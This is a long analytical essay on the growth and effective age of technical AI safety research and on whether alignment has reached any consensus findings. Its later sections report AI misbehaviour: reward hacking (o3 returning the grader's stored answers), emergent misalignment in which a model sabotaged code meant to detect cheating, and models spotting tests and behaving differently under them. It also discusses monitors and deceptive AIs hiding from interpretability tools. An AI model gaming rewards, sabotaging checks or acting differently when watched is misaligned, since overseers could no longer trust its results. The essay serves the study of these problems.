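Derek John de Solla Price, a historian of science, made a general version of this argument in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), claiming that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. The claim is on the book's first page, according to the foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* traces the claim to a book Price published in 1961.

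Price also put the point in terms of work. A young scientist starting out in 1963 could expect, at the end of a normal career, to look back and find that 80 to 90% of all scientific work had happened during it. This follows from the growth rate alone. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes Price's estimate that science, measured by the number of journals, doubles every 10 to 15 years. If a field doubles every *D* years, the share of all its work that falls in the last *L* years is:

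share = 1 − 2^(−*L* ÷ *D*)

In a field with a doubling time of 15 years, someone with a 35-year career has been around for 80% of all the work to date, and someone with a 50-year career for 90%. Technical AI safety has a doubling time of 3.6 years, so 80% of the work was done in the last 8.4 years and 90% in the last 12. Someone who joined in the summer of 2017 had therefore been around for about four fifths of all the work by the end of 2025.

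This formula doesn't include the size of the field, which is why Price could say that his claim held for any reasonable definition of a scientist. Likewise, if McAleese missed half the field in every year, the true total is twice the estimate, but the share of recent work and the effective age don't change.

Price's example, science as a whole, shows that a field can have mostly recent work without being young. Science had been growing exponentially for so long that in 1700, 1800 and 1900, too, most of the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. *Big Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) still gives the share as 80 to 90%, nearly sixty years after Price's book, with the scientific literature doubling every 12 years. Yet physics was hardly young at every one of those dates. Likewise, if technical AI safety keeps growing by 21% a year, people in 2040 will be able to say that half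 of its work happened in the previous four years, however much the field has found out by then.

A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed that AI capabilities research grows by 30–40% a year. At that rate, its effective age would be only three to four years, less than that of technical AI safety. Yet few people would excuse slow progress in AI capabilities on the grounds that the field is young.

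Faster recruiting would lower technical AI safety's effective age further. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* proposes raising the field's growth from about 20% a year to 50%. After five years at 50%, the workforce would be 7.6 times as large, but cumulative effort would be only about four times as large (the author also gets a fourfold increase), because most of the new people would have joined too recently to have done much. Effective age would fall from 5.5 years to 2.9.

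This growth can't continue forever. Price thought the growth of science would have to slow within a century, because two more increases like those it had already been through would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog (recorded by Today in Science History). His warning was at least premature, since Baker and Powell (2024) point out that scientists and their output have kept multiplying. Technical AI safety is small enough to have plenty of room to grow. At 21% a year, it would take until about 2052 to reach the 100,000 people said to be working on machine learning in 2023.

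Once recruitment stops, effective age rises by one year every year. If the workforce levelled off at the 731 FTEs projected for the end of 2026, its effective age would rise from 5.2 years to 15.2 by the end of 2036, and cumulative effort would reach about 11,100 researcher-years.

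## Should every researcher-year count the same?

The estimate of 3,000 researcher-years counts a year of solitary theory in 2003 the same as a year of testing chatbots in 2025. Many people in the field would object, though they disagree about which year should count for more. Their objections concern how far the work can be divided among researchers, whether it addresses the right problem, and how much experience and equipment the researchers had. AI agents also complicate the estimate, because they now do some alignment research and no headcount includes them.

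### Work that more people can't speed up

Soares argues that alignment researchers "don't (seem to) stack". If they did, four times as many of them would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he sees each talented newcomer with a vision of how to solve alignment start a separate research programme that doesn't speed up anyone else's. Suppose each vision takes one person 30 years to carry out. Ten visionaries then give the field ten chances of success, but the first success still takes 30 years. After three years they have put in 30 researcher-years between them, as many as one vision needs, but none of them is close to finishing.

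Soares gives a more detailed toy model in *a note about differential technological development*. He supposes that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If *W* is the total work, *n* the number of researchers and *S* the length of the longest piece that can't be split, then:

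shortest possible time = the larger of *S* and *W* ÷ *n*

Forty people could do everything in 25 years, with four on the slow pieces and 36 on the rest, and hiring one more wouldn't make it any faster.

A crude weighting based on this would count no more than 40 researchers in any year. In the central case, that reduces the total since 2001 from 3,140 researcher-years to about 750. If there were only 25 researchers in 2015, the capped total is about 470. Soares made up his numbers to illustrate a point, so neither figure is an estimate, but they show how much the two measures can differ. Researchers have already put in three times the toy model's 1,000 person-years, but if the slow pieces were started in 2016, they would still need another 15 years.

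Soares thinks that observing the behaviour of current models is easy to divide among many researchers, while finding the right concepts is slow. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on a subtly bad framework for years. The people who eventually replace it grew up with it, and have both the technical skill to see what is wrong and the youth to start again. If alignment needs three such replacements, even a huge workforce won't get through them in five years.

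One person replied to Soares that several groups already work in parallel on interpretability and on scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves), and that both areas have grown. The same person suspected that a direction may not be very productive if a researcher pursues it for years and persuades nobody to join. On that view, a year spent alone on a grand vision might deserve less weight than an ordinary year.

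One commenter on Soares's note pointed out that his examples were nearly all mathematical or theoretical, whereas engineering can absorb many more people, as it does in wartime. Another replied that engineering comes later, because nobody yet knows even in principle what aligning a powerful AI would involve. A third noted that parts of interpretability are slow too, such as working out how to interpret the current type of network at all. So sorting papers by topic wouldn't cleanly separate serial work from parallel work.

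A better estimate would trace which results depended on which earlier ones, then measure the longest chain. For learning from human feedback, the step from Atari games to summarizing text took about three years. That is less encouraging than it looks, because a chain like this can only be traced for ideas that worked. The estimate would miss an idea that takes 30 years to work out and is only in its twelfth.

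Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered the timing of such work when human-level AI seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. He thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done then rather than later. Researchers might pick the wrong danger or approach, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. He called this problem nearsightedness.

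Ord's discount has only a small effect on the total. Counting the central case's 440 researcher-years before 2016 at a tenth of their value lowers the total from 3,140 to about 2,740. He also thought that a year of early work on recruiting people or choosing a better direction could be worth ten typical years. But later headcounts already include the people recruited, so a bonus for recruitment would count their work twice.

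Ord accepted that some research needs many steps in sequence and should start early, but he was least sure of this consideration. The examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Soares considers even 25 years optimistic. Whether researcher-years are a good measure depends heavily on who is right, and neither offers much evidence from alignment itself.

### Work on the wrong problem

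John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes a harsher criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* (2024). He thinks most of the field works on problems because they are easy, and neglects the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares this to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who choose tractable problems produce results and attract colleagues, while people who attack the hard ones have little to show for years. Wentworth had hoped the field would settle on a paradigm, but now fears it is settling on the wrong problems.

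If he is right, most researcher-years should count for little or nothing. He doesn't give a percentage, so this table applies several possible shares to a total of 3,000.

| Share counted as relevant | Reason for trying it | Relevant researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Agent foundations' share of the people on McAleese's 2025 roster | 40 |
| 5% | Soares's guess at how a real workforce would perform | 150 |
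| 10% | A pessimistic round number | 300 |
| 25% | Share of Silva's safety papers on alignment training, scalable oversight or agent foundations | 750 |
| 50% | An optimistic round number | 1,500 |

The 5% comes from an aside in Soares's toy model. He thought it more realistic that the 900 person-years of shareable work would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. In that case, 900 of the 18,000 paid person-years would be useful.

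A constant relevant share, like a constant undercount, leaves effective age unchanged, but a falling share raises it. If all the work before 2016 was relevant and only a tenth of the work since then has been, the central case gives about 710 relevant researcher-years, over 60% of them from before 2016, and an effective age of nearly 12 years instead of 5.2. So if the field has drifted towards easy problems, as Wentworth complains, it is smaller than it looks but also older, which weakens the case for excusing it as young.

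The case against a heavy discount is that incremental work accumulates, even when researchers aren't aiming at the hardest problem. Learning from human feedback developed this way, from simulated robots to commercial chatbots. Under the same note by Soares, one commenter argued that people may not need a complete theory of alignment. They might develop a "craft" that works for current models, use those models to improve the craft, and stay ahead as AI advances. If so, a modest paper on making today's models act as intended is part of the main progress on alignment. But this only works if AI advances slowly enough for the craft to keep up.

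Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also provide a little experimental evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for ways to make a small language model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Agents that started with a survey of the published literature closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20.7% for agents without the survey. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck. If it is real, ordinary papers were useful to later researchers. Wentworth could answer that sycophancy is an easy problem with public tests, so it is no surprise if papers about such problems help to solve it.

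Someone could estimate the relevant share by asking researchers from rival schools of thought to read the same random sample of papers and mark the ones that would matter for aligning very capable AI. The researchers might disagree as widely as Nguyen and Barnett did with their commenter about who works directly on alignment. If so, each school would have its own relevance weight.

### Newcomers and better tools

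A fast-growing field always has many beginners. If the field grew 21% a year and nobody left, 32% of researchers would have less than two years' experience and half would have less than 3.6. The average would be 5.2 years, the same as the field's effective age, because current researchers would have done all the work so far. Since some people leave, the real average is probably lower.

The only direct figure for researchers' experience seems to come from the 28 people whom Chen and colleagues recruited to compete with their agents, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. That average would fit a field growing by 21% a year if about a fifth of its researchers also left every year, but 28 people are a poor sample of the field. The study excluded anyone with less than a year's experience, which raised the average. Senior researchers at AI companies may not have wanted a few hours'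 work at $150 an hour, which would have lowered it.

If a researcher's first two years in the field count for half, the total falls from 3,140 researcher-years to about 2,640, assuming nobody leaves. With enough turnover to bring average experience down to 2.5 years, it falls to about 2,280. So even a fairly large discount for inexperience changes the total less than the choice of whom to count.

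Newcomers' years may not deserve less weight. Someone who joins after ten years in machine learning is new to alignment but already knows how to run an experiment. In Soares's account, young researchers are the ones who get fields out of bad frameworks, which would be a reason to give newcomers extra weight. Settling this would take career histories linked to some measure of which work later researchers used, and nobody seems to have collected that data.

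Tools are a stronger reason for unequal weights, because researchers had no general-purpose models to test until about 2020. Chen's agents could retrain a small language model in about half an hour on a single graphics processor and soon learn whether their idea had worked. In 2003, Yudkowsky could have spent years on the same idea without learning whether it worked. Counting each researcher-year before 2021 as a tenth of one cuts the central total by a third, to about 2,070 researcher-years, and the effective age to 3.4 years.

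No single discount suits all early researcher-years. Someone could estimate a discount by timing today's researchers on an old question. Until recently, modern tools might have saved almost no time on a proof about how an AI should reason. Early researchers couldn't have answered a question about how language models behave under pressure, however long they worked on it. Some of their concepts also helped later researchers decide what to test.

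The tools argument can also be repeated forever. If Leike is right that the field is still on "easy mode", researchers in 2035 could count work from 2025 at a tenth of its value for the same reason. If researchers always discount earlier work, the field will always look young, so they can't use the tools argument to excuse a lack of agreement indefinitely.

These discounts also overlap. A beginner's paper from 2012 about an imaginary AI might lose half its weight for inexperience, nine tenths of the rest for poor tools and nine tenths of what remains for irrelevance, leaving 0.5% of its original weight. But the paper might be irrelevant because its author was inexperienced and had nothing to test. Multiplying the discounts would then count the same problem three times.

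### AI agents as researchers

Anthropic researchers have tried giving parts of alignment research to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe alignment progress as limited by the number of human researchers. They report that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. If agents did as well in the rest of the field, research effort could grow as fast as companies could buy computing power.

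Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, leaking private information and obeying hidden instructions in a document. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of the team's results.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
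3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers or using test data.
4. The agent trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters.
5. An evaluator scored the model on three to five tests, posted the result, and the agent started again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

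A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% for alignment on an automated audit covering the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

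These results are impressive but cover a narrow kind of task. Every failure already had public tests or an automated audit, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. The check for lost abilities was also loose. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but these drops passed the check because the samples were too small to rule out chance. Anthropic's web page for the study is more boldly titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's term "well-characterized" describes the failures better.

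The study also compared the agents with the 28 human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents got a score after each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

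The exchange rate between agent-hours and human hours depends on how they are compared. Five agents working for 6.4 hours put in 32 agent-hours. If the best human idea took eight hours, an agent-hour was worth a quarter of a human hour. But that idea was the best of about four for each failure, which together took up to 34 human hours, so perhaps an agent-hour and a human hour were worth about the same. At $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, the agents were nearly 40 times cheaper. None of these rates accounts for what the people would have achieved if they had been allowed to test and revise their ideas.

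Prices also show why agent-hours should not be converted one-for-one into researcher-hours. At 1,800 working hours a year, 3,000 researcher-years is 5.4 million hours. The same number of agent-hours would cost about $22 million, not counting the computers for the experiments, and nobody would expect spending that amount to reproduce everything the field has learned since 2001.

One reason is that agents may duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, labour or the means of dividing it up, coordinating it and combining the results. When Chen's agents couldn't read one another's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in single runs. Sharing results didn't make their methods varied, though, and 98% of those for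 sycophancy used the same basic technique. In another trial, teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea lost their extra variety within about 20 attempts. The agents tended to converge on similar methods, whereas Soares complains that people all go their own way.

The larger reason is that some research doesn't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables is being used on unfamiliar data. Opus 4.8 had six days for each, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

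They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to similar failures.

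The evidence from Kirgis and colleagues is limited. It covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and plans to repeat the work with newer ones. Still, the team judged that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. If so, another thousand agent-hours on those questions would have added almost nothing, though they might have added a lot on Chen's problems.

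A usable conversion would start from the human time that agents save. Let *H*₀ be the hours people would need to finish a project without agents, and *H*₁ the hours they need with them, including writing instructions and checking the output. For a result of the same quality:

AI contribution = *H*₀ − *H*₁

A project might need 2,000 human hours, of which 1,200 are engineering. If agents do all the engineering but people spend 500 hours instructing and checking them, the AI contribution is 700 hours, or about 0.4 researcher-years, however long the agents ran.

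Measuring that would require randomly assigning researchers to do comparable projects with or without agents, with the same computing budget and freedom to revise. Judges would have to grade the results without knowing which projects used agents, and the count would have to include failed runs and the time people spent building tests. In Chen's study, people checked each candidate test by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers, and the $4 an hour doesn't include that time. The measurement would also need repeating for different kinds of research. Checking is quick when a test gives a score, but it could take longer than doing the work when an agent produces a plausible argument about a system nobody has built. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models are "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right".

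Leaving out AI labour probably causes only a small error in the total up to the end of 2025. AI companies were already using language models to help interpret and monitor other models, but coding agents only became widely popular late that year. From 2026 onwards, a count of people will miss more and more of the work on failures that already have tests, though it may miss much less of the work on the problems Soares and Wentworth consider hardest.

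## Has alignment research produced a consensus finding yet?

Rival schools of alignment research agree on several facts about how current AI systems behave, but on almost nothing about how to align systems more capable than people, the question that drew many researchers to the field. Whether the field has produced a consensus finding therefore depends partly on whether a fact about today's models counts as one, and partly on how an outsider could tell that researchers agree.

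### Measuring agreement from citations

In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) proposed a way to tell, without asking experts or reading the papers, when a scientific literature has settled. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, they assumed that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with. A divided field should then contain groups of papers that mainly cite one another.

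The sociologists adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, reused the procedure with small changes. It has five steps:

1. Search a database for papers on a question.
2. Link each paper to the papers it cites, within a window of years. The typical age of a cited paper sets the length of the window.
3. Use software to find communities, meaning groups of papers with most of their citations inside the group.
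4. Calculate how sharply the communities separate, and adjust for the number of papers, since the score depends on the size of the network.
5. Move the window forward and repeat.

The measure of separation in step 4 is called modularity, or *Q*. Suppose a network has *m* links. For each community, let *L* be the number of links inside it and *d* the number of link ends attached to its papers. If we ignore the direction of citations, then, adding over all communities:

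*Q* = Σ [*L* ÷ *m* − (*d* ÷ 2*m*)²]

The first term is the share of links that stay inside the community, and the second is the share that would stay inside by chance. Two equal camps that never cite each other score 1 − ½ = 0.5. If 55% of citations stay inside the camps, the score is 0.05. *Clusters*, a set of sociology course slides, uses the same values, 0.5 to illustrate rivalry and 0.05 to illustrate consensus.

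Climate research is one of Shwed and Bearman's clearest cases. Separation was high at first, then dropped sharply, and by the early 1990s researchers had settled the main question, whether humans were causing climate change. They moved on to narrower questions, such as how clouds behave in a changing climate, but their new papers kept citing a common core of work, a pattern Shwed and Bearman call a spiral. The UN climate panel published its 1995 report just after separation dropped and its 2007 report well after the main question was settled.

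Research on smoking and cancer went in cycles instead. The Conversation dates the initial evidence to the late 1950s, but the dispute kept returning for decades. This was partly because tobacco companies funded studies that were likely to find no effect, and a citation network doesn't show whether a dispute is real or funded in this way.

Falling separation also doesn't show what a field has agreed on. adams and Light analysed 19,430 publications and found that separation fell between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s and then stayed low. They had to read the most-cited papers from four periods to find out that researchers agreed children of same-sex parents fare no differently from others.

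Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the procedure is of little value unless it separates approving citations from hostile ones. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that their critics had misunderstood what the communities were for, and that sorting citations would bring back the expert judgement the procedure was meant to avoid. But the critics have a point, because several papers in the same-sex parenting literature cited one dissenting study only to debunk it, and such citations make a field look more united than it is.

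Conversely, separation within a field can be mistaken for disagreement. Virologists and social scientists, for example, can cite different papers without disagreeing. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that separation in HIV/AIDS research generally rose between 1988 and 2008, while the field was advancing rapidly.

Nobody appears to have applied the procedure to alignment research, and it would probably work badly. Citation databases miss the forum posts where much of the early argument took place, and 59% of the narrow safety papers that Silva found for 2020–2025 are from 2025. When a literature is small, a few papers can change the score a lot, which is why adams and Light left out their earliest years.

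The closest substitute is Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the two groups were equal in size, the modularity would be about 0.33. But this finding measures who writes papers together, and it doesn't measure divisions between rival schools inside alignment.

### Asking researchers, or reading their textbooks

A survey measures agreement more directly than a citation network does. In a large survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

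Researchers can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and their guesses about the community's. Respondents guessed well about which research directions were popular, but they expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities research as incompatible, and most didn't. Judging consensus by asking researchers what the field believes could easily lead to the same mistake.

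Textbooks are a useful sign of consensus because an author has to decide what students can take for granted. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* combined this sign with the citation method. In research on journal impact factors, modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s, and an influential textbook and a new edition of a handbook appeared at about the same time. But textbooks tend to arrive late, and a single author can present one school's opinion as settled.

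Alignment has textbooks and long surveys, but much of its reference writing is still a catalogue. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organises 800 links into research agendas, points newcomers to the standing critiques of those agendas, and tracks ideas that didn't work out. A catalogue like this helps new researchers, and it is also what one would expect from a field without a shared core.

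Other indicators of consensus are worse. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* describes a 1988 claim that fields whose journals reject more papers have less consensus, which other sociologists promptly disputed. By that measure, the big machine-learning conferences would look deeply divided, but they may reject many papers simply because they receive so many.

### Three tests for alignment

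Since none of these methods can settle the matter for alignment, it is more practical to test individual findings:

- **Independent replication.** Have other groups reproduced the result, preferably on different systems?
- **Acceptance by rival schools.** Do people who disagree about the danger of AI, or about how to reduce it, still accept the result?
- **Use as a premise.** Do researchers build on the result without arguing for it again?

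The last test is the closest to the definition of a consensus finding, but a whole field can build on a mistake, so it needs the other two. Four findings are plausible candidates. These are rough judgements about each:

| Finding | Replicated | Accepted by rival schools | Used as a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their reward signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on human preferences improves instruction-following | Yes | Yes, if the claim stays this narrow | Yes |
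| Narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour | Yes | Largely, though not the explanation | Increasingly |
| Models can detect that they are being tested | Yes | Largely, though not how much it matters | Yes, in designing tests |

### Systems exploit flaws in their reward signals

The best-known demonstration comes from *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a 2016 OpenAI post in which Clark and Amodei trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

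The boat could be an isolated case, so a stronger test measures how the failure grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising.

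Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved a model from its starting point. When the method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the top score, this formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, and pushing further makes the answers worse. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log *d* in place of the second *d*. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak but didn't eliminate it.

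The behaviour has since appeared in commercial models that nobody had set up to show it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 30% of its runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, compared with 0.7% on a larger, more general set. The model could usually see the scoring code in the first set. When asked to speed up a program, it once wrote code that found the grader's stored correct answer and returned it.

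This finding easily passes all three tests. Yudkowsky wrote about wireheading in 2001, and Amodei, Olah and colleagues included reward hacking among their five concrete problems in 2016, although the two camps agree on little else. Chen and colleagues could use a monitor to watch their AI agents for banned shortcuts without needing to persuade readers that agents might take them.

Both sides can accept the boat example, but they still dispute what the behaviour means. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward mostly reinforces whatever habits produced it, so a trained system won't necessarily have reward as its goal. If he is right, a better test might fix a system that exploits a bad one, but if not, a more capable system could learn to go after the scoring process itself.

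### Training on human preferences improves instruction-following

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI ran the main experiment, published in 2022 as *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI used both to train versions of GPT-3. People preferred the largest trained model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when the original's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion.

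Some of this gain came from the example answers, but training on preferences improved on the examples alone. Anthropic and Meta reported similar benefits with their own models. In 2024 Huang and colleagues openly reproduced OpenAI's results on summarising text, after working through many implementation details that could determine whether the method worked.

Rival schools accept the finding partly because it is so modest. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can still agree that the method makes a chatbot more useful. Researchers can also rely on the finding without following the original procedure. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices.

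One of the two remaining disputes is about how much training on preference data adds. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a large model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data. Judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This suggests a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a small amount of further training can teach it the style of a helpful answer.

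The other dispute is more serious for alignment. Preference training rewards what people approve of, which isn't always what is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers from models before and after such training. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the models better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. So the finding holds for tasks that people can judge and weakens as judging becomes harder.

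### Narrow fine-tuning can produce broad misbehaviour

This finding is the most surprising of the four, and much newer than the others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazis and statements that AI should enslave people. The original model gave almost none.

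In the control conditions, training on secure code didn't have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent purpose of writing it seems to matter.

Other groups reproduced the effect within months. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found it in several families of open models, including one with only half a billion parameters, after training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent, addressing the concern that the first models were partly broken. A team at OpenAI traced the effect to internal features resembling a toxic persona and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. *Nature* published a version of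 the original study in January 2026, with misalignment rates of up to 50% in more capable models.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported a related effect in a more realistic setting. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at coding tests, then trained it on real coding environments where such cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

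People with opposite expectations have accepted the basic effect but disagreed about whether it is bad news. It can look like proof that a model's good behaviour is fragile. But Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, said in 2025 that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good traits had become linked. If making one trait worse also worsens the others, improving one might improve the rest.

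Researchers increasingly use these models as test subjects without checking again that the effect occurs. They don't yet agree on why it occurs, or how often it would occur under ordinary training. The 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, and an AI judge graded the answers.

### Models can detect that they are being tested

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (May 2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked models to estimate the probability that each one was a test, and scored the estimates by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

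That shows that a model can spot a test when asked, which is less alarming than it sounds. Humans scored even higher, so many tests were easy to recognise. It would matter more if models spotted tests without being asked and then behaved better.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to follow written rules against deception. The rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour fell when the researchers added such remarks to the reasoning and rose when they removed them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising that they might be in a test.

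Anthropic found the same awareness in its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which voiced suspicion of being tested in roughly 13% of automated audit conversations, according to its system card. When the company suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, some misbehaviour became more common.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is somewhat like the climate panel's reports, supports this finding. Written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, it states that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use. The report is only weak evidence that this literature has settled, because the smoking and climate cases show that such reports can come before, during or after that point. The dispute is now about how far a clean test result can still be trusted. Nobody knows how often a model suspects a test without writing that down.

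### Agreement about systems that nobody has built

All four findings describe models that researchers can run again. No claim about systems more capable than their overseers can pass the first test yet. Researchers can only argue about how far the present findings extend to such systems, and their opinions vary widely.

The researchers Berg and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally didn't think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. They were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theory. They agreed to some extent, but only about what to work on. Almost all of them were recruited from LessWrong.

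*Expert Survey* (2025) found a similar preference for practical work. It scored each research area by multiplying its average importance rating by its average tractability rating, both out of five. Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, and capability forecasting ranked first. Some of the averages seem to come from only four people.

Outside the safety field, agreement is mostly about whether to worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 4.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.92 for the whole sample. But the experts disagreed about whether people could switch off a dangerous system, a question Wiener raised in 1960 and now called the off-button problem.

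The most recent poll, reported in CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, asked in 2026 whether deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. CaML is a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings. On the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% of voters agreed with the claim. A panel of 14 researchers was close to evenly split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist expected a cat-and-mouse contest between the systems and the tools.

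Neither group represents alignment researchers well. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted the criticism. Forum voters don't have to be researchers. Still, if forum voters lean heavily one way on whether a major research programme would work when it is most needed, and a panel of researchers doesn't, the question is hardly settled. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the organisers' next set of polls, mentions that people they talked to had very different intuitions about where the community stands.

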